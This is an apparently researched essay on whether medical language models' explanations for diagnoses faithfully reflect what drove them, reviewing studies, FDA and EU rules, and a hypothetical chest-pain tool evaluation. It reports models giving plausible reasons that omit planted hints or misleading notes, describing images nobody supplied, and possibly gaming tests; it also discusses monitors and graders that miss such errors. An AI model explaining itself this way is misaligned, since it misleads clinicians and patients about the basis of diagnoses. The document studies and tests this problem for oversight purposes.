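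Colleagues can ask questions that probe a doctor's explanation for a diagnosis. A consultant might ask a junior doctor, "Would you still suspect a clot if the scan were clear?" The answer shows which findings the diagnosis is supposed to depend on. A model can answer the same question, and the consultant can then give it the case with a clear scan. If the model's diagnosis differs from the one it predicted, its explanation is wrong. It is reasonable to require a model's explanation to pass such a check if doctors are going to rely on it as they would on a colleague's.

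### When one error repeats across hospitals

Chandak and colleagues asked each model about every dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The models' answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians than on the others (average correlation −0.005).

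The physicians answered each question only once, so the study does not show that a single doctor is less consistent than a model. But it suggests that advice may vary from doctor to doctor, while a model will usually give different patients the same advice. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, but if a model made a diagnostic error just as consistently, the same mistake could reach patients in every hospital that used it.

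Repeated errors also make second opinions less useful. If each doctor misses an unusual form of a disease 10% of the time and their errors are independent, two doctors will both miss it only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If a model always misses the disease in a certain group of patients, asking it again will not help them. Doctors' errors are not fully independent, because many doctors learned from the same textbooks, so the advantage of asking a second doctor is smaller than this example suggests.

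Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions also affect millions of people, such as a supreme court ruling that binds a whole country. They think the standard should depend on the stakes and not on whether a machine is deciding. But by that rule, a model that serves hundreds of hospitals should face a stricter standard than one doctor does, so in practice they and their critics would agree about that model.

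The risk that a model will repeat an error is mainly a reason to test outcomes on more patients and a wider range of them, including unusual cases. A faithful explanation might help a doctor catch the error in one patient, but it would not show how many others were affected. A second opinion from a different model could also help, because Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the models varied among themselves and how much the physicians did. But their study covered values, and different models could still make the same medical mistakes.

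### Knowing how other people fail

Doctors have long experience of how colleagues go wrong, but much less experience with language models. They know that a tired doctor may skip a question and that a surgeon may lean toward surgery, and they can allow for this when they hear a colleague's explanation.

Research by Bonezzi and colleagues, described in Young (2022), suggests that people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. Medical evidence supports this, since experts often failed to predict their colleagues' errors on skin disorders. A general feeling that doctors are easier to understand is therefore a poor reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

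When a radiologist describes a shadow on an X-ray, colleagues can normally assume that there was an X-ray. Doctors sometimes record examinations they did not perform, but colleagues would treat that as a serious lapse. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images that nobody had given them. Readers will naturally assume that the evidence in a model's explanation exists, so this difference supports holding the explanation to a stricter standard, in which someone checks that the evidence is real.

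### Running the same case again

Researchers can give a model thousands of versions of one case, and it starts fresh each time unless they let it keep a memory between runs. A doctor would get tired, recognize the patient and try to be consistent.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured what influenced models when they recommended a physician to a patient, then compared this with 21,143 of the reasons they gave. The models often cited the physician's rating and price, which did influence their recommendations. A physician's position in the list accounted for 8.2% of the measured importance, but no more than 4% of the reasons mentioned it. Gender and ethnicity, which the models could infer from names, accounted for 3.0% and 3.5%, but at most 0.03% of the reasons mentioned either. A physician with a Hispanic woman's name was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be recommended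 than one with a white man's name.

A factor's share of importance and how often explanations mention it are different measures, and a single explanation could fairly leave out such a small influence. But the effects add up over thousands of recommendations. Only the repeated tests detected them, and the paper concludes that a rule relying on the models' own explanations would have detected none.

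The best reason for regulators to ask more of a model's explanation than of a doctor's is that developers can test whether the model's explanation is faithful. The test results are useful to every hospital that uses the same version. Nobody could run the necessary tests on doctors in ordinary practice, so it would be unfair to require them to prove that their reasons are faithful. Even if tests on a model directly reveal what influenced its answer, explanations are still needed, because a doctor with a patient usually has only the explanation to read and needs to know how far to trust it.

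The tests have limits. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking a model to explain its answer may change the answer, so a developer should also test how the model behaves when nobody asks for reasons. The results may no longer hold after an update to the model. Outsiders also need enough access to repeat the tests, or they will have to rely on the developer's own account of the results.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that regulators should assume AI explanations will continue to be unfaithful, but it counts an explanation as "completely faithful" only if it describes a system's whole behavior and distinguishes it from every other AI system. A doctor needs much less. For example, the claim that one patient's age decided the diagnosis covers a single fact, and anyone with access to the model can test it.

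## What regulators require, and what clinicians catch by reading explanations

Developers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful, but regulators in the United States and Europe do not generally require such tests. They currently ask mostly for information about how a developer built and tested a system, plus enough detail for a doctor to check its advice. This approach assumes that doctors who can check advice will catch the mistakes in it, but trials only partly support that assumption.

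### When American software escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress made an exception for some software that advises professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exception. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

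1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
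4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

A model that analyzes a chest X-ray fails the first criterion no matter how well it explains its answers, but one that analyzes only the radiologist's written report can pass. Software that advises patients or their caregivers does not qualify.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and issued the current, corrected version on January 29. The current guidance is not binding, and developers can take another approach that satisfies the statute.

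Under the current text, software that gives one specific diagnosis, instead of options to consider, fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that lists possible diseases based on a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may name a single disease if the alternatives are "highly improbable" and a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the result. Many hospitals would want to use a language model this way.

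The exception still does not cover urgent decisions. A program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but the FDA will treat it as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The same goes for a program that sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

### What counts as a basis the doctor can review

For the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should list the information it needs and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the software is likely to work for their own patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag data problems such as missing or corrupted values.

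One program that passes lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines it applies, describes how the patient's details match the criteria in them, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

One example that fails is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer tells users the program's purpose, its intended patients, and that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still finds three faults. Users can't tell which information from the patient's record or the radiologist's report the program considered. They have no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, or about the data's mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity. The developer also doesn't give them "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

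A program for choosing depression treatments also fails the FDA's test for a reviewable basis. It shows which patient information it uses, but it doesn't provide the full reports of the clinical studies behind its ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA therefore treats the outside evidence as part of that basis, along with the patient's details.

The phrase about key variables comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because a variable that influenced a recommendation is one of its causes. Suppose a model rules out heart disease because a man is 45, but its explanation cites his normal cholesterol instead. The explanation then omits the key variable. On a strict reading, software that often does this should not qualify for the exception.

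But the FDA does not recommend any test that would expose the mistake, such as changing the man's age to see whether the answer changes. It does say that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. Those tests could show that doctors understand the reasons and feel able to review them, but doctors might do so equally well if the reasons were plausible and false.

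The kidney example shows why this gap is wider for language models than for older software. A program that chooses a treatment by matching the patient to guidelines can give that match as its explanation, but a language model can give the same explanation after choosing the treatment some other way. The doctor can then confirm that the reasoning is sound, in Barez and colleagues' sense, without learning what the model relied on.

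Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to help doctors check the software's advice, which is sensible when doctors can check everything that matters. It works less well when a model's reasons are persuasive but unfaithful, because the FDA gives up its own review and relies on the doctor's, which can't reveal what produced the answer.

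The FDA takes account of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no prompt. The agency says the bias is worse in urgent decisions, so it holds that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion. The agency assumes that doctors with enough time and training can review the software's recommendations independently.

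### Health record software and the end of model cards

A separate set of American rules covers AI tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification program for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

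ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for predictive tools. It defines them as technology that derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce an output, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). This definition is broad enough to include a language model. From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes included who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed, its known risks and how its developer would maintain it. People came to call these attributes the AI "model card".

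The requirement will soon end because ONC's final *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule, known as HTI-5, eliminates the model cards, along with a duty on developers to apply risk management to their predictive tools. The version proposed in December 2025 would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including a revision to "fully remove" the model cards. The final rule cuts only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

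The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, says the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on January 1, 2027. In early December, the model card requirement is therefore still formally in force, but only for a few more weeks. In *HTI-5 Final Rule*, ONC argues that the change cuts developers' compliance costs and supports innovation. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports total savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, not just the model card change.

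The model card requirement never called for faithful explanations. The cards described a tool in general, so a doctor could read all 31 attributes without learning why the tool suspected sepsis in a particular patient. The requirement also applied only to tools that came with certified software, as Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so it did not cover a chatbot that a doctor opened in another window.

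Their removal still makes it harder to judge an explanation. A doctor who knows that a developer never validated a model on pregnant patients has a reason to distrust its account of a pregnant patient's symptoms, however fluent it is. Developers may still disclose some of this information, because the FDA recommends that those who want the device exception describe their software's purpose, data and validation, which overlaps a good deal with the model card. But this recommendation is nonbinding, whereas the model card was a condition of certification.

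### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software is high-risk by this definition because of how European device rules treat it.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and help deployers interpret that output.

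Because of the words "where applicable", a developer has little to describe if its system can't explain individual outputs. The instructions must be correct, but a paragraph that a model writes about one patient is not part of them. A developer would have a harder time defending instructions that told doctors the paragraph showed how the model reached its diagnosis, because the experiments on planted hints suggest that this claim about the product would often be false.

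Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A misleading explanation would make the output harder to interpret correctly, so a regulator might object to one under this article. But Article 14 sets no test for explanations, and a hospital could meet most of the article's requirements with a model that gave no reasons.

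Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes systems that triage emergency patients but not diagnostic devices in general, so most patients whose doctor consulted a diagnostic model could not use Article 86 to get an explanation.

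Even an emergency patient would get the explanation from the hospital, not the developer. The hospital could report that the model gave the patient low priority and that a nurse accepted the ranking. That would be true and might satisfy the article, but it would not explain why the model ranked the patient low. If the hospital copied the model's stated reasons into its reply, it could unknowingly give the patient a false account.

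Under the Act's 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of diagnostic devices in December 2026. In December 2025, as part of a revision of device law, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a section of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

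### European device and data protection law

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already applies to diagnostic software. It requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically and to design its software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability could be hard to achieve with a language model that gives different answers to the same record. But the regulation doesn't require a device to explain individual results, so a manufacturer can comply by proving that a system works, even if it gives no explanations. This is close to the Validation View that Holm describes.

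The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. Under Article 15, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment.

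The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

A court that asks what was actually applied is asking about the computation, and a perturbation test can check the kind of explanation it suggests. An explanation composed afterwards to sound reasonable would meet this standard only if it happened to be right.

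The right rarely applies to diagnosis, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor normally makes the final decision. It could apply more often if doctors merely approve what a system recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient might argue that a hospital draws strongly on a diagnostic model, but the doctor's separate duty to examine the patient would weaken that argument.

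### Principles shared by three regulators

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published voluntary joint principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

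These definitions rest on the assumption that an explanation of the logic describes the real logic, but they include no way to check this. That mattered less when the usual explanation was a developer's description of a program. A language model writes its own description, which can be easy to understand and still wrong. The principles encourage developers to consider who needs the information, when, and in what form. That advice would support telling a doctor, next to each explanation, how reliably the model's explanations have matched its behavior, but it doesn't require anyone to measure this.

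None of these texts requires developers to prove that a model's reasons for a diagnosis are faithful. The GDPR right sets the most relevant standard but seldom applies. The other texts depend on professionals noticing when advice is wrong.

### Biased advice with heat maps

The best-known test of that dependence, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), predates most medical use of language models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each clinician saw vignettes, which included a chest X-ray, about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

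Some vignettes came with no AI advice, some with advice from a standard model, and some with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone. The explanations were heat maps highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly relied on.

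Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73.0% of the diagnoses. The table shows how far each kind of advice moved that figure.

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no effect, and even at the top of that range, over a third of the loss would remain.

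This was a fairly generous test of reading explanations, because a heat map that highlighted an area irrelevant to pneumonia gave an alert reader grounds to reject the advice. Even so, most of the clinicians' losses remained. But a heat map shows only which areas of an image a model used, and many participants were not radiologists. A written reason that named a finding might have been easier to check.

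In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. To explain its advice, the system either marked the relevant area of the image or compared the image with similar past cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw past cases. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%.

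Physicians thus accepted good advice more readily when the system pointed to a spot on the X-ray, but they got no better at rejecting bad advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations in general help or hurt. But an explanation can raise average accuracy without helping physicians catch errors, and studies that report only the average would miss this.

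### Wrong advice from language models

Written advice from a language model gives doctors more to check than a heat map does. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received advice without errors, and the other half received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors for three of the vignettes.

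Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with some wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. These averages include three vignettes on which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the unadjusted gap on those was about 23 points.

The physicians had the training and time that the FDA's criterion presupposes, but they still missed errors often enough to matter. The trial doesn't establish that giving reasons made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice, because it didn't compare advice with reasons to advice without them. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice harming the second.

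In a larger experiment, radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its diagnosis with a chain of thought. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic decisions in radiology* (2025), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists reviewing cases with images. Some radiologists had no AI support, while others saw the model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. Accuracy with the chain of thought was 12.2% higher than with no support, 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7% higher than with the comparison.

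Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. This is plausible, because a radiologist who reads that a lesion has a smooth edge can check the edge. But the average gain is not enough to prove it. Explanations could also raise accuracy by persuading doctors to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, as the marked X-rays seem to have done in Prinster and colleagues' experiment.

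Their result also doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful. A doctor who checks a claim about the lesion's edge will either find an error or gain evidence, whether or not the edge influenced the model. By reading the explanation, a doctor can catch a finding the patient does not have, a mistaken medical claim, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given.

Reading an explanation is much less useful for catching an influence it leaves out, such as a wrong diagnosis in an old note, because the findings it cites may all pass the doctor's check. Linzmayer and Elhadad's monitor missed most hint-driven answers when it read only the visible response, even with a clean copy of the case. A doctor has more medical knowledge than the small model used as the monitor, but usually has less time and no clean copy.

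The trials therefore give some support to rules that require checkable reasons, but little to rules that treat checking as a sufficient safeguard. They also don't show whether faithfulness itself helps doctors. To test that, researchers would need to give doctors wrong advice with two equally convincing sets of reasons, one that names what misled the model and one that doesn't, and count how many errors the doctors catch with each.

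### Why ratings of finished answers do not measure faithfulness

Afolabi and colleagues' first three experiments used redactions, answer positions and hints. In the fourth, they asked people how good the models' answers were. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where the public asks doctors medical questions.

Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers. They saw each original post with its three answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The physicians scored five qualities from 1 to 5. The lay raters used the same scale to rate how easy the advice was to act on, how easy it was to understand and how trustworthy it seemed.

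| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
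| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models on everything except logical consistency. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers the most useful but the hardest to understand. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, perhaps because those answers contained more detail. With Gemini, lay people tended to trust the answers that physicians rated more accurate.

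In 450 judgments, the physicians also flagged one answer for an invented fact and eight for "silent error correction", where a model fixes a mistake in its reasoning without mentioning it. These low counts are hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a concise answer with no unnecessary details, so the physicians would not have seen most of any reasoning, including its mistakes.

The ratings were not very consistent either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the average score was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten lay people. Usually only one doctor reads the answer in a clinic, so the reliability of a single rater matters too. By the standard conversion formula, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one lay person. The physicians were mostly residents and came from specialties as different as dermatology and anesthesia,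 which may have added to the disagreement.

The physicians in this experiment scored accuracy, completeness, urgency and logical consistency. Afolabi and colleagues describe the experiment as comparing physicians' assessments of "explanation faithfulness" with lay people's trust, but none of these four qualities is faithfulness. The first three concern the medical content of the advice. Logical consistency concerns whether the parts of the text agree with each other, which they can do even when the justification is invented.

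More raters or better agreement would not show whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose two models give a woman with pelvic pain the same answer, word for word, but one weighed her symptoms while the other matched her post to an old forum thread with a similar title. The first model's explanation may be faithful and the second's is not, but raters who judge only the text have no basis for scoring them differently. This is plausible because the posts came from a public collection dating from 2020, and some may have been in the models' training data.

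The study's own hint experiment supports the same conclusion. The physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers to Claude's, but the researchers had found mentions of the wrong hints only in Claude's explanations. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. But a hospital that chose between the two models based on the physicians' ratings would not have learned which one was more likely to disclose what influenced its answers.

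The physicians would have revealed more about faithfulness if they had spent their time on a simulatability test, in which each physician uses the model's explanation to predict its advice on an altered version of the post.

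## Which standards of faithfulness oversight can demand

A regulator or hospital that wants more than a convincing explanation has to decide what the explanation must prove. The table lists four possible standards, from easiest to hardest to meet.

| Standard | What a developer must show | Who could test it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The stated reasons are medically correct, and the patient's record supports them | Hospitals, regulators or researchers | The record, the visible response, and clinicians to compare them |
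| Influence | The model discloses or resists influences known to distort diagnosis | Hospitals, regulators or researchers | Permission to run altered records |
| Prediction | Explanations let observers predict the model's answers about similar patients, to a set level | Hospitals, regulators or researchers | Permission to run many similar records, and observers to make the predictions |
| Computation | Explanations match the model's internal computation | The developer, or outsiders it gives access to | The model's internal activity, and specialists who can interpret it |

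### Reasons that fit the record

Clinicians test whether an explanation meets the support standard by comparing each of its statements with the patient's record and medical knowledge. Like a doctor reading the explanation in practice, they can catch invented findings and faulty reasoning but will miss an influence on the answer that the explanation leaves out.

Developers can already train models to meet the support standard. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards reasoning that satisfies scoring rubrics designed by clinicians, and *Clinical-R1* (2025) rewards explanations that cite facts from the case and reject rival diagnoses. Both call the result "faithful", meaning faithful to the evidence. But a model could learn to cite the right findings after choosing its diagnosis some other way. A developer can therefore meet the standard without making the model's explanations more accurate about how it decided.

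*MedAgent-R1* (2026) checked whether a model trained to write sentences that medical evidence supports had earned its reward through cruder tricks: searching for texts that restated its answer, writing vaguely, or copying its sources. The paper found little sign of any of these. As evidence against vagueness, for example, it reported that the model used 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for a version trained only on correct answers.

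Hospitals will want software to do some of the checking, and that software also needs testing. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, yet it labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three models accepted a coherent account of a flaw that could not occur. An automated medical grader could make the same mistake with a fluent but wrong account of a disease.

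A high average score can also hide dangerous gaps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models satisfied 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes checklist items but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. The review therefore recommends capping the score of any response that omits something critical.

With those precautions, the support standard is attainable now. Clinicians could check a sample of explanations before purchase and keep sampling afterwards.

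### Influences the model discloses or resists

The influence standard requires planted-hint tests that use distortions common in medicine, such as a copied misdiagnosis or a colleague's unsupported opinion. Afolabi and colleagues ran their hint tests through AI companies' ordinary developer interfaces, so a hospital could do the same without seeing a reasoning trace.

These tests detect only the influences that someone thought to plant. Barez and colleagues add that a low disclosure rate indicates unfaithful explanations, but a high one doesn't prove that the other stated reasons affected the answer. A developer could also raise the rate by having the model end every explanation with "I considered all earlier notes and opinions". Testers should therefore count how often explanations cite an influence that didn't change the answer.

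Resistance to hints is easier to verify, because the tester only has to compare answers. It is also better for the patient, who gains more from a correct diagnosis than from an honest account of a wrong one. But a developer could train a model to resist only the published hints, leaving it vulnerable to others, or train it to resist so strongly that it ignores real evidence. MamaBench, which *A rubric landscape* describes, tests for the second problem with 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. In each pair, one changed detail changes the correct diagnosis, and the test measures how often models keep the original one. A fair test would mix such cases with others that add misleading remarks, which should not change the diagnosis.

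Mayne and colleagues warn that hint tests will become uninformative as models get harder to mislead, because hints will change few answers, leaving few explanations to check. That has not yet happened with every kind of hint, since GPT-5.4 still followed bare assertions about half the time.

Regulators could require developers to publish faithfulness test results for a specified list of influences on a model's answers. If regulators also set a strict pass mark, most models in the published tests would fail it. Newer models may do better, which is a reason to test them before setting a pass mark.

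### Explanations that predict the next answer

The prediction standard uses the simulatability test, which can expose a misleading explanation even when nobody knows what misled the model. Its main weakness is that explanations may help predict the model's answers for ordinary patients but not for unusual ones. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

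A rule that demanded nearly perfect predictions would exclude all 18 models in the study, because even the best explanations removed only about a third of observers' errors. A rule that explanations must reliably improve predictions is attainable for short records with two possible answers, but nobody has shown that it is attainable for full hospital notes. A regulator should also set a minimum share of correct predictions, because observers can improve a lot and still be wrong too often.

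A developer could meet this standard by having a different model write the explanations, since those helped observers almost as much as the model's own. A hospital might accept that, but it should not present the explanations as the model's account of its own reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measure as a training reward. That would make it less reliable as a test, because the model might learn to write whatever helps the particular observers used in training. Testers would then need new patients and different observers.

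### Explanations that match the computation

Only the computation standard directly tests whether the explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues propose linking each written step to the internal activity behind it, then suppressing that activity to see whether later steps and the answer change. This could catch written steps that have no effect on the answer, as well as hidden shortcuts that outside tests were not designed to find.

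Checking a model's stated reasoning against its internal computation is far from practical. Suppressing one signal can disturb others, because a model spreads its computation over many parts. Detailed methods scale poorly to large models, and those that need less computation mostly show correlations. Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognize reasoning that did not produce its answer, but they say it is unclear whether such a model would learn meaningful patterns.

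Li and colleagues' experiments show how uncertain the results can be even in an open-weight model. They suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a security flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11 verdicts, so the signal probably mattered, but not by a wide margin. They also tried seven times to find a compact place in the model where a false appeal to authority altered its answers, and failed each time. The effect may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it, so these failures do not prove that the model's explanations were unfaithful.

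Medical evidence is scarcer still. *A rubric landscape*, a review dated October 2026, found no clinical study that compared a model's internal reasoning with its stated reasoning. It found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested causes by removing evidence. That count is too low, because Matton and colleagues had published a similar test on medical questions in 2025. The review had a single screener and no complete search log. But its finding about internal reasoning fits the rest of the evidence, which is little more than a few traced prompts, such as the preeclampsia case.

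A developer could appear to comply by publishing only the cases in which its method worked, so outsiders would have to choose the cases and the developer would have to report every failure. For now, a regulator could reasonably ask for this kind of analysis after a serious incident or for a few selected cases, but not for every diagnosis.

### A hospital buys a chest-pain tool

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads the notes of emergency patients with chest pain, names the most likely cause and gives reasons. The hospital can run its own records through the tool, but it sees only the visible response. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

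The hospital collects 200 past records, half of them from patients who had a heart attack, and removes personal details. Two cardiologists confirm each diagnosis without seeing the tool's answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI judgment in science, and the hospital follows a similar one. It keeps a verified copy of each case, makes one known change at a time, compares the results, and records the date and the kind of access it had. The cardiologists decide in advance whether each change should affect the diagnosis.

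The hospital also needs to know how often answers change without a clinical reason. When Bolla and colleagues reworded exam questions without altering the clinical content, 49% to 90% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. The hospital therefore adds a neutral line, "arrived by taxi", to every record as a control.

| What the hospital does | Invented result | What the result would justify |
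|---|---|---|
| Clinicians compare the stated reasons with the unaltered record | The record supports every reason in 194 of 200 explanations (97%) | Showing doctors the reasons as a list of findings to check |
| Adds the neutral line | 8 of 200 answers change (4%) | Treating a similar rate in another test as noise |
| Adds the triage remark "probably reflux" to 96 heart attack cases that the tool had diagnosed correctly | 18 answers switch to reflux (19%), and 6 of those 18 explanations mention the remark | Hiding triage opinions from the tool and testing it again |
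| Changes troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, from normal to high in 90 cases where the tool had ruled out a heart attack | 81 answers change (90%) | Telling doctors that the tool usually responds to troponin, once cardiologists have reviewed the other nine cases |
| Asks clinicians to predict the tool's answers in 150 pairs of similar patients | 70% correct without explanations, 80% with them | Telling doctors that explanations are some help in anticipating the tool, but not a dependable guide |

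The most serious problem is the triage remark, which changed 12 of the 96 diagnoses without appearing in the explanation. The neutral line changed only 3 of the same 96, so little of this effect is due to chance.

The hospital can be less sure of the exact rates. With 96 records, the true share of answers that switch could be from about 12% to 28%. The observed disclosure rate is one in three, but it is based on 18 answers, so the true rate could be from 16% to 56%. The hospital has learned that such remarks are dangerous, but it has only a rough idea of how often an explanation would reveal one.

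The 80% average for similar patients partly obscures lower accuracy in the cases where a wrong expectation could do the most harm, which are those where the tool gave the two patients different answers. This happened in 40 of the 150 pairs. Clinicians who had read the explanations foresaw 22 of these changes and missed 18.

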